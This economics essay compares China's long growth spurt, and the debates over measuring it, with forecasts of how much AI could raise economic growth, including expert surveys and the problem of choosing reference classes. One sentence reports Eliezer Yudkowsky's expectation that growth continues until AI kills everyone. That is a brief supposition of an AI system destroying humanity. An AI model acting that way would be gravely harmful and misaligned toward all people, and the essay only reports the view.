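China, with more than a billion people, has grown fast for longer than South Korea or Taiwan did. When market reforms began in 1978, its output per person was 2.6% of the American level, adjusted for price differences between the two countries. By 2023 it was 30%, according to *The Neoclassical Growth of China* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao, 2026).

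China's growth sped up before it slowed. Output per person grew an estimated 7.6% a year from 1977 to 1991 and 8.6% a year from 1991 to 2010 (Pritchett and Summers, *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, 2014). Total output was growing a little over 6% a year just before the pandemic and grew 5.2% in 2023 (Fang and Meyer, *The Arc of the Chinese Economy*, 2025). The official growth rate was 5.0% in 2025 (China Daily, *China's GDP surpasses 140t yuan for the first time*, 2026) and 4.6% in the first nine months of 2026 (Xinhua, *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3*, 2026).

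### Growth accounts for China

Economists disagree widely about how much of this growth came from TFP, partly because they calculate its share differently. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues report that from 1978 to 2023, output per person grew 7.68% a year and TFP grew 3.05%. By the usual growth accounting formula, TFP contributed about 40% of the growth, but they put its share at 80% using the same data.

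The gap comes from how Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues treat investment. Suppose TFP rises 3% and the capital share is one half, the value they use for China. Machines earn more, so firms buy more of them until capital has grown as much as output, and output ends up 6% higher. The usual formula attributes 3 of those 6 points to TFP and 3 to capital. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues attribute all 6 to TFP, because firms would not have bought the machines without it. They count capital growth as a separate contribution only to the extent that it exceeds output growth. The table shows both versions in percentage points a year, with the first column calculated from their figures.

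| Source of growth in output per person, 1978–2023 | Usual formula | Crediting the extra investment to TFP |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | 3.05 | 6.10 |
| Capital | 4.36 | 1.30 |
| More of the population in work | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The first column is the one to compare with Young's accounts for the four smaller East Asian economies. China's 3.05 points of TFP growth are more than he found for any of them, but he counted better schooling as added labour, whereas here it is part of TFP. With the Penn World Table's capital share of 0.42 instead of one half, China's TFP growth would be about 3.8% a year.

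Xiaodong Zhu, whose work Fang and Meyer summarise, also thinks productivity mattered more than investment. He estimates that TFP grew about 4% a year until 2007 and about 1% a year since. He measures investment in 1978 prices. Because the prices of buildings and machines had risen faster than other prices, this puts investment at about 25% of output in the early 2000s, instead of the usual estimate of 40%. In his simulation, holding investment down to 15% of output from 1990 to 2007 lowers yearly growth only from 9.5% to 8.5%. The simulation assumes productivity growth stays the same, though, and a country that bought fewer foreign machines would probably have learned less from them.

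Michael Zheng Song, an economist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, attributes 30 to 40% of China's growth before the 2008 financial crisis to productivity, and 10 to 20% since. Zhu's figures imply a similar share for the earlier period, about 42% (4 points out of 9.5). Both economists date the sharp slowdown in productivity growth to about 2008.

Much of the early TFP growth came from moving people and goods to where they were worth more. By 1983 family plots had replaced collective farming, which raised harvests and freed workers for factories. Zhu estimates that better farming and the move into industry together added about 1.5 percentage points a year to TFP growth from 1978 to 2007, mostly in the 1980s. Most of the workers who left farming went to private firms and businesses run by towns and villages, and few went to state firms. The government also closed or sold many small state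 firms. Zhu thinks this helped a good deal, but he doesn't estimate how much.

For 2000 to 2005, he attributes 2 points a year to lower trade barriers between provinces and 1 point to freer foreign trade. Looser rules on where people could live and work added another 1 to 1.2 points. The total of about 4 points equals all TFP growth in the period, leaving none to be explained by better technology. The estimates probably overlap, since the gain from a worker moving to a coastal factory may be counted under both migration and trade.

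Labour contributed less, and its contribution has since reversed. One estimate attributes 15% of the rise in income per person between 1980 and 2010 to having more working-age people for each child and pensioner. The table's figure of 0.27 points is far smaller, partly because the working-age share of the population fell from 75% in 2010 to 68% in 2021.

### A one-sector model of catching up

Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao asked how simple a model could reproduce China's growth. In their model, the economy makes a single good, which people either consume or turn into machines. Output is *Y* = *K*^0.5 × (*AL*)^0.5, where *K* is the stock of machines, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. Households decide each year how much to invest, giving next year's consumption slightly less weight than this year's. The model has no farms, banks, foreign trade or industrial policy. China's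 only link to the United States is that its technology is a fraction of the American level, and this fraction rises over time.

The gradual rise in technology explains why catch-up growth can last for decades, a long-standing puzzle in the standard growth model. In that model, machines in a country as poor as China was in 1978 return about 500% a year, so people would invest enormous sums at once. If technology catches up slowly, extra machines become worth buying only as methods improve, so investment and growth are spread out.

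An earlier version with the same title, Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao (2023), covered 1995 to 2019. Over those years Chinese output per person rose from 6.6% to 25% of the American level, and the model matched the rise closely. The model describes the path of productivity with three numbers: the starting level, the final level relative to the United States and the speed of catching up. China's growth closely resembled that of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan from the same starting income, though it was slightly below their average.

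The close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose the model's productivity path to match measured TFP, which explains most of the growth. In the 2026 version they used measured TFP directly and chose the base year for comparing the two countries' productivity that gave the best fit. The model is a better test of whether investment responded to productivity as theory predicts. Investment did so until 2008, but afterwards China invested much more than the model implies.

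The forecasts depend mostly on where China's productivity stops catching up. In the 2023 version, American growth overtakes Chinese growth by 2043, and Chinese output per person levels off at about 44% of the American level. The 2026 version moves the date to 2034 and the level to 38%. It assumes that China's TFP, now 44% of the American level, will reach only 45% by 2046 and then grow no faster than America's. Japan's catch-up stalled at 55%, South Korea's at just under two thirds and Taiwan's at 81%, so China would stop lower than any of them. If China's TFP headed for 70% instead, its output per person would reach 72% of the American level by 2100, and American growth would not overtake Chinese growth until 2055.

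A shrinking population makes fast growth harder. The United Nations expects China's population decline to reach 1.7% a year in the long run. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues calculate that TFP would then have to grow 4.7% a year to keep total output growing at 3%. They say AI and automation make such a rate conceivable, but they see little historical evidence that it would last.

Chinese growth has slowed since 2019, but not yet nearly fast enough to reach about 1.5% by 2034. It would have to fall from 4.6% by 0.4 points a year for eight years, about twice as fast as it has fallen since the pandemic began. An IMF working paper that Fang and Meyer cite projects a gentler decline, with potential growth of 4.2% in 2025, 3.4% in 2030 and 2.2% in 2040 if China makes no major reforms.

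### Checking the official figures

All these accounts rely on Chinese statistics. Local officials win promotion partly by meeting targets for growth and investment, and local governments pay for the offices that collect the figures. Since the mid-2000s the provinces' reported output has added up to about 5% more than national output, because the National Bureau of Statistics marks the local figures down. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examines whether the bureau marks them down enough.

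Value-added tax revenue provides a check on China's official figures for industrial output. Firms pay the tax on the value they add, which is also what GDP measures, so revenue from industry should grow about as fast as industrial output. The revenue is also hard to fake, because the authorities can compare a seller's invoices with the buyer's. Until 2016, three quarters of the money went to the central government, so a local government that reported tax on invented output would have lost real revenue. Between 2009 and 2016, tax revenue from industry grew 5.3% a year, while official industrial output grew 8.7%, both before adjusting for inflation.

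After similar corrections for shops, wholesalers and construction, estimated growth from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points a year below the official rate, or about 2 points after adjusting for inflation. By 2016, official output was 13% too high. This method assumes that firms paid a constant share of output in tax. The corrections start in 2010 because in 2009 the government began letting all firms deduct tax on new equipment, which cut revenue.

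Chen and colleagues also used satellite images of lights at night, electricity use, rail freight, foreign trade and national tax revenue. They measured how these related to each province's industrial output before 2008, then used those relationships to estimate output in later years. For 2014 to 2016, their growth estimates were 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points below the official rate, not far from the 1.4 points in the tax estimates. For 2010 to 2013, the tax estimates were about 2.2 points a year below the official rate, but the estimate that includes night lights was 0.6 points above it. The evidence that official figures overstated growth is therefore much stronger for 2014 to 2016 than for 2010 to 2013.

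Some provinces later admitted to inflating their figures. After corruption arrests, Liaoning cut its reported output by 22% and Inner Mongolia by 11%. Song, another of the four researchers, has since said that the national bureau corrects most local distortions and that misreporting nationwide is "quite limited". But Thomas Rawski, an economist at the University of Pittsburgh, suspects that consumer prices rose faster than the official index, which would make reported real growth too high even if the output figures were right.

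If the tax estimate is right, China's average annual growth from 1978 to 2023 was only slightly lower, at about 8.6% instead of 8.9%. If the same overstatement continued until 2023, the average would be about 8.3%. Growth in the decades before 2010 is more uncertain. The economist Harry Wu's series shows slower growth than the official one, and some editions of the Penn World Table use it, which may explain the 7.0% average for 1978 to 2011 in FRED's older data. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues preferred the official series because it agrees better with energy use and construction activity.

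### How long spurts last

In 2014 the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers predicted that China would slow down, mainly because fast-growing countries usually do. They found that a country that grew a percentage point faster than average in one decade typically grew only 0.2 to 0.3 points faster than average in the next.

They also looked at how spurts of fast growth end, using a method that divides each country's record into periods of at least eight years. In 28 of these periods, output per person grew by more than 6% a year. These spurts lasted a median of nine years, and median growth afterwards was 2.1% a year, about the world average. Only two were followed by even faster growth, in South Korea in 1982 and in China in 1991. The nine-year median is imprecise because the method can't detect spurts shorter than eight years and seven of the 28 were still under way when the data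 ended in 2010.

By then, China had kept growth above 6% for 33 years, longer than any other country in the data. In official figures, growth per person stayed above 6% until 2018, but if the tax records are right, it dropped below 6% several years earlier.

Pritchett and Summers's forecast for China has held up fairly well. Using only past growth and income levels, they predicted that output per person would grow 5.0% a year from 2013 to 2023, while extending the recent trend would have given 9.7%. Official growth was between 5 and 6%. They had also warned that spurts of fast growth often end in a sudden collapse, but China slowed gradually.

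Ovaska and Sumell, who used longer records, found that growth above 8% has lasted up to 50 years and growth of 4 to 8% up to 70 years, and that countries eventually settle at about 1 to 2%. The 50-year maximum depends on the single most extreme case, unlike the nine-year median. A forecaster estimating how long a spurt will probably last should start from the median, while the maximum is more useful for judging whether a forecast is without precedent.

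Justin Lin Yifu, an economist at Peking University, compared China with a narrower set of countries and made a more optimistic forecast. In 2019 China's output per person was 22.6% of the American level, about the same percentage as Germany in 1946, Japan in 1956 and South Korea in 1985. Output per person in each of those countries then grew by more than 8% a year for 16 years. Lin concluded that China could grow by about 8% a year until 2035 but would probably grow by 5 to 6%. Germany is a poor comparison because much of its growth after 1946 was recovery from the war. China's official growth rate was between 3.0% and 5.2% in each year from 2022 to 2025.

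### Whether the base rate applies to rich countries

None of the 28 spurts began in a country at the technological frontier, so the data can't show how long a spurt there would last. Most were in poorer countries catching up, and a few, such as those in Gabon and Angola, depended on oil. The same method finds no distinct fast or slow periods in the United States or France. Growth in rich countries is so steady that extending Denmark's growth rate of 1890 to 1916 forward to 2010 would have given an error of only about 1%.

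Many spurts ended long before the country ran out of foreign methods to copy. Brazil's output per person grew 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years, although the country was still much poorer than the United States. So the base rate may still apply to AI, even though a frontier economy doesn't depend on copying.

Pritchett and Summers found that a country's growth rate predicted slowdowns much better than its income did. They estimated that a country with China's 2011 income had a 4.5% chance of a sharp slowdown if its growth was average, and a 14.4% chance if it was growing as fast as China. Slowdowns were most common at an income roughly three times higher, but the risk there with average growth was still only 5.7%. Some things that end growth spurts, such as debt crises and badly chosen investments, could also happen in a rich country. The median spurt length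 of nine years is therefore weak evidence about an AI boom, but it is a reason to doubt any forecast that extends a few years of very fast growth for decades.

### Investing more than 40% of output

China has also shown that a large country can invest more than 40% of its output for years in peacetime, a rate in the range that some models of an automated economy require. The official investment rate was 45.2% of output in 2010 and 42.7% in 2016. Chen and colleagues put it at 43.9% in 2010 but only 35.6% in 2016.

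China's high saving rate does not show that families would choose to save so much. In 2016 households received about 62% of national income and saved about 31% of it, according to surveys, which comes to 19% of output. Total saving was 46% of output in the official figures and 40% in the corrected ones, so firms and governments did more than half of it. Much of the investment after 2008 also depended on borrowing. Local governments had to raise about 70% of the money for a 4 trillion yuan stimulus package, and they borrowed most of it. Total credit in the economy rose from just over 100% of GDP in 2008 to nearly 300% in 2020.

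The extra investment brought little extra growth. Song estimates that the return on capital fell from about 20% before the financial crisis to 10% by 2020. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues held the investment rate in their model at its 2009 level of 44%, they got a richer China after 2009 than the real one. They attribute the gap to low-return projects and overstated investment figures. Local governments built railways that carried few passengers, and developers built far more flats than people needed.

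Investment has since fallen. In 2020 the government limited how much property developers could borrow. In 2025 investment contributed only 0.8 percentage points of China's 5% growth, according to China Daily. In the first nine months of 2026, spending on fixed assets fell 7.2% from a year earlier, and spending on property development fell 20.6%, according to *中国发布丨国家统计局：前三季度国内生产总值1071071亿元，同比增长4.6%* (2026) on the state-run news site 中国网. These figures include land purchases, and local officials have inflated them in the past, so the true fall in investment may be smaller. Even so, China's experience suggests that an economy can save enough for very fast growth but will not keep investing as much once new buildings and machines earn much less than the old ones did.

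## How the choice of comparison shapes growth forecasts

Pritchett and Summers forecast China's slowdown by looking at what had happened to other fast-growing countries. Anyone forecasting growth with AI also has to choose a comparison, and that choice largely determines the forecast. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts, published between March 2023 and September 2025, of how much AI will add to yearly growth. The sources include the IMF, the OECD, Goldman Sachs, the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group at the University of Pennsylvania) and academics such as the economist Anton Korinek. The table shows about half of the forecasts, from lowest to highest.

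| Forecast | Extra growth, percentage points a year | What the number rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Savings from early AI tools on about 5% of tasks |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 | A similar formula, with savings that grow over time |
| OECD, for the United States | 0.25–0.6 | Savings on tasks, less a Baumol effect |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.8 | The American computer boom |
| Aghion and Bunel | 1.3 | Electricity in Europe in the 1920s |
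| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | Savings on tasks, about as large as those from the electric motor or the personal computer |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | Savings on office work, plus faster invention |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 (total growth) | Full automation within 20 years |
| Epoch AI's model | 30 (total growth) | Automation of most tasks as computing power grows |

Aghion and Bunel's two rows show the effect of the comparison most plainly, because each is just the growth AI would add if it matched an earlier technology. The bottom two rows assume that machines take over nearly all work. They give total growth rates, so the growth added by AI is two or three percentage points lower. Ege Erdil, lead author of Epoch AI's model, said he did not personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

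Growth rates during the spurts fall in the gap between 2.8% and 18%, but none of the 14 forecasts bases its figure on a spurt. Epoch AI cites East Asia only for comparison with one of its model's results.

Some of the 14 forecasts also share methods or assumptions. The IMF's forecast for Europe, the European Central Bank's for the euro area and Penn Wharton's all use Acemoglu's method or some of his inputs. The Bank for International Settlements took its productivity assumption from Goldman Sachs and from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. So the many forecasts below one point are weaker evidence for modest growth than their number suggests.

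Forecasters sometimes compare AI with earlier computing without deciding to, because of the data they use. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which adds AI to a model of the climate and the economy, calls most existing estimates conservative because they rely on historical data in which AI is mostly counted as part of the wider computing and communications industry.

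Even when forecasters agree on a historical comparison, it can imply two different dates for a boom. Goldman Sachs's economists noted that past productivity booms began about 20 years after a breakthrough, when roughly half of firms had adopted it. Counting 20 years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 puts the boom in the early 2040s. But 69% of firms in a four-country survey already reported using AI by early 2026, so judged by adoption, the boom is already due. Most of those firms use AI very lightly, which makes the later date more plausible, but the historical pattern alone can't show which date is right.

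### Forecasting from what AI companies spend

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, tried to avoid choosing a past technology as a comparison. They started with the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. The companies' plans and analysts' estimates implied about $755 billion for 2026.

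Their method assumes that a company keeps building data centres until one more would only break even. If it suddenly builds far more, it must expect each one to earn much more than before. In their model, the capital a company wants rises in proportion to its productivity, so they can infer the expected improvement from the size of the surge. They estimated that productivity in the AI sector would rise 2.7-fold, which alone would add 5 percentage points to American output by 2030, or a little over 1 point a year.

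The paper then allows for two more jumps of the same size, each with a 50% chance. If both happen, the extra growth by 2030 is 58 percentage points according to the abstract and about 40 according to the introduction. That is 12% or 9% a year over four years, which puts the top case among the growth spurts.

Wachter and Wachter used share prices to estimate a 4% chance of another jump in each year after 2030. A 4% yearly chance of a 170% rise averages nearly 7% a year, close to the long-run growth they expect, so these jumps probably explain most of that growth. But the growth would come in rare bursts, with a 44% chance of no jump at all in 20 years.

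Estimating growth from AI investment relies on companies' expectations, which can be wrong. AI investment in 2025 was about 1.2% of American GDP, just under the 1.5% that telecommunications investment reached in the late 1990s. The same method would have predicted a large productivity boom from telecoms in 1999, yet many of those companies went bankrupt within a few years. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* adds that the estimate depends on assumptions about market power and the chance of further booms. A company may also build data centres to stop rivals from taking its customers, which raises investment without implying much extra output.

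People who expect very powerful AI don't all expect explosive growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who suggested growth of 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, whose main expectation is growth of about 5% a year until AI kills everyone.

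### A survey that separated AI from growth

Published forecasts rarely show whether their authors disagree about AI or about the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked about the two separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from think tanks), 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the US public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

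Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to underrepresented economists, which lowered the economists' growth forecast for 2050 under rapid AI progress from 4.0% to 3.5%. The exact figures are therefore less reliable than they look.

Respondents gave the odds of three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030:

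- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory.

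An ability counted only if AI could do the task about as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios described what AI could do, and respondents had to judge how widely people would use it. AI may already have reached the software part of the slow scenario, judging by METR's results on longer software tasks. But those tasks have checkable answers, unlike many freelance jobs.

The table gives forecasts for American growth as yearly averages over the five years before each date. The first column is an average, and the other single figures are the median of each group's best guesses. The range runs from the typical member's 10th-percentile forecast to their 90th-percentile forecast. The last column covers the middle half of the members' best guesses.

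| Group | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth to 2030, overall view | Growth to 2050, overall view | Growth to 2030 if rapid | Growth to 2050 if rapid | Range for 2050 if rapid | Middle half of members, 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 3.0–4.5% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 3.1–10.0% |
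| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.6–5.0% |
| Public | 18.1% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 3.1–7.0% |

Even the economists' overall forecast of 2.5% is higher than most official and private forecasts, which are close to 2%. Their 3.5% forecast for a world of rapid progress is below the 4.1% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973, and no group's median forecast is near 30%.

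### The parallels respondents used

Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Some respondents compared AI with the computer boom of the late 1990s and expected a temporary boost. Karger and colleagues estimate that the boom added about 0.65 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The economists' overall forecasts imply that AI will add about half as much by 2030 and about the same by 2050.

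Superforecasters were the only group whose main reason was the historical growth trend. AI policy experts wrote more than the other groups about an investment bubble.

The growth spurts don't appear among the main themes, but several economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever had, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. That is true of peacetime, but the American war economy grew 14% a year for five years in the official figures, and about 10% a year for four years even by Kuznets's lowest estimate.

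The fifth of respondents who expected the fastest growth by 2030 wrote mostly about AI making scientific breakthroughs, or about a world so changed that American GDP would no longer mean much. The others mostly argued from what earlier technologies had done.

The survey's design may have pulled forecasts towards past growth rates. Respondents saw a chart of past growth as they made each forecast, and Karger and colleagues say this may have kept their answers too close to it. The researchers also asked experts to check any growth forecast above 30% in case it was a typing error. Experts could keep the forecast if they meant it, and the checks changed the medians very little.

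### Disagreement within groups and between them

The survey only partly supports the common description of the debate as economists against technologists, because knowing which group a person belongs to helps little in predicting their forecast. Under rapid progress, the AI experts' median growth forecast for 2050 was 1.8 percentage points higher than the economists', but a quarter of the AI experts expected 3.1% or less and another quarter expected 10% or more. About a quarter of economists and just over a third of AI experts expected growth of at least 5% by 2030, also under rapid progress.

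Karger and colleagues then measured the sources of the disagreement. They combined the economists' forecasts into one distribution and split its variance, a measure of how widely the outcomes spread, into four parts. The table gives the results for growth. The researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios because they had asked for ranges only for the rapid scenario and the overall view.

| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
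|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts reflects individual economists' stated uncertainty. The disagreement between economists is almost entirely about how much a given level of AI would raise growth. Cunningham had earlier compared published forecasts and concluded the opposite, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

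The 0.3% figure depends on how much difference economists expect AI to make to growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But if rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7% to 20% raises the overall forecast by little more than a tenth of a point. The researchers' hypothetical example assumes a larger effect. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens, while another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Both expect only 2 to 2.4% growth otherwise. In this example, the scenarios account for 89% of the variance.

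The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030. Two people who both assume rapid progress by then may picture very different AI in 2050, so some of the 19.4% could reflect disagreement about AI after all. The 2030 forecasts avoid this problem and show nearly the same pattern, but 2030 leaves little time for even very capable AI to spread through the economy. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have pictured the same scenario differently, although the written answers suggest that most who departed from it expected robots to lag behind software.

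A second survey supports their view for the near term. In February 2026 another panel of experts answered a shorter version of the same questions. Its economists gave rapid progress a median chance of 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey. Their overall growth forecast for 2030 was the same, at 2.5%, and their forecast for 2050 was 3.0% instead of 2.5%. People seem able to become much more confident about AI progress without changing their growth forecasts much.

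Cunningham and the survey can both be right, because they compare different things. Acemoglu assumed AI much like that of 2024, while Korinek and Suh assumed machines that could do everything within 20 years, so their papers differ mainly in the AI they describe. The survey gave all respondents the same descriptions of AI. Most economists expected growth of 3 to 4.5% in a world where AI outperforms people at most tasks, while Epoch AI's model gives 30% once AI can do 50 to 70% of them. That gap mostly reflects different views about economics, including how fast firms adopt AI and how much the remaining human tasks slow everything else.

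### How the weights change the headline

Two forecasters can agree on the possible outcomes and still publish very different forecasts. An invented example has three possible growth rates over ten years: 2.5% if AI resembles electricity, 8% if it resembles an East Asian growth spurt, and 30% if machines supply the labour.

| Weight on 2.5%, 8% and 30% | Median | Mean | Growth that matches expected output after ten years |
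|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 2.5% | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 8.0% | 12.4% | 18.1% |

The means are weighted by probability. In the top row, 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.05 × 30 = 4.7, and nearly a third of the total comes from an outcome with a 5% chance. The last column allows for compounding. After ten years of growth at 2.5%, 8% or 30%, the economy would be 1.3, 2.2 or 13.8 times its present size. With the top row's weights, the average is about 2 times, equivalent to growth of 7.4% a year.

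Someone who is 80% sure that AI resembles electricity could honestly report a growth forecast of 2.5%, 4.7% or 7.4%. A central bank planning for the most likely future would want the 2.5% figure. A government deciding how much to prepare for a large change should also look at the mean, because the median does not reflect the chance of such a change.

The same arithmetic narrows some public disagreements. Clancy put the chance of explosive growth (about 20% a year in that debate) at 10 to 20% if AI comes to do the vast majority of tasks. If growth would otherwise be 2.5%, the mean of that forecast is about 4 to 6%, roughly twice the present rate. Besiroglu's probability of 65% gives a mean of about 14%. They still disagree a great deal, but Clancy's forecast also implies much faster growth than today's.

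The survey's headline figures are medians, so they also leave out the tails. A quarter of the AI experts thought that, if AI progress was rapid, growth in 2050 had at least a 10% chance of exceeding about 16%.

### Base rates and causal models

Choosing the weights means choosing which past cases matter. Philosophers have long known that this choice can't be made from the cases alone, and they call this the reference class problem. A 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to both the class of smokers and the class of marathon runners, which have different life expectancies. One old answer is to use the narrowest class with enough members to give a reliable figure, such as smokers who run marathons. This fails for AI because the narrowest class, economies in which machines can do all the work, has no members.

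The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the problem also affects people who don't define probability as a frequency. Someone who treats probability as a personal degree of belief, for example, must still decide which facts the belief should depend on. In his view every probability is relative to some condition, so "the chance of 30% growth" is incomplete until the condition is stated. In many disputes about AI and growth, one person gives the chance of 30% growth starting from today and another gives the chance once machines can do everything.

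Base rates help forecasters avoid being misled by convincing stories. In 2013 there were many good explanations of why China would keep growing at its usual pace. Pritchett and Summers instead based their forecast on the experience of other countries, which required no theory of the Chinese economy. Their forecast was much closer to China's actual growth than an extension of the recent trend was.

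But a base rate is a reliable guide only if the causes of the past cases still operate. Davidson's economist in 1600 would have had centuries of evidence against 3% growth and would have been wrong, because the causes of growth were about to change. A century of 2% growth at the frontier is strong evidence about economies in which people do most of the work, but much weaker evidence about an economy in which firms can buy labour as they buy machines.

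The psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example of when to override a base rate. Suppose a formula based on past behaviour gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone would ignore the formula, because the injury is easy to see and its effect on the professor's plans is obvious. Meehl warned that people think they have found such exceptions far too often, and so override good formulas.

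Automated labour meets these conditions only in part. Almost everyone agrees that an economy able to manufacture its own workers could grow faster, since this follows from a short growth-accounting argument. They disagree about how much faster, and the models' estimates depend heavily on uncertain assumptions, such as how much computing power it takes to match a human brain. The injury hasn't happened yet either, because people still do most of the world's work.

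A causal model is more trustworthy if it also explains the past. Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American automation since 1950 before projecting it forward, and it predicts a slow acceleration in growth. No fully automated economy has existed, so Binder's model of one can be checked against less history, and any errors in it are harder to find.

The two methods can be combined by using each for a different part of the question. Davidson in effect did this in 2021 by estimating the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives this century separately from the chance that explosive growth follows. Past technologies and growth spurts can help forecast how fast AI is adopted and how long a boom lasts, but forecasting what happens once machines do nearly all the work requires a causal model. Automation will arrive gradually, so there may be no single day to abandon the base rate. A forecaster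 can instead shift the weights as machines take over more work, from something like 80/15/5 towards 40/30/30.
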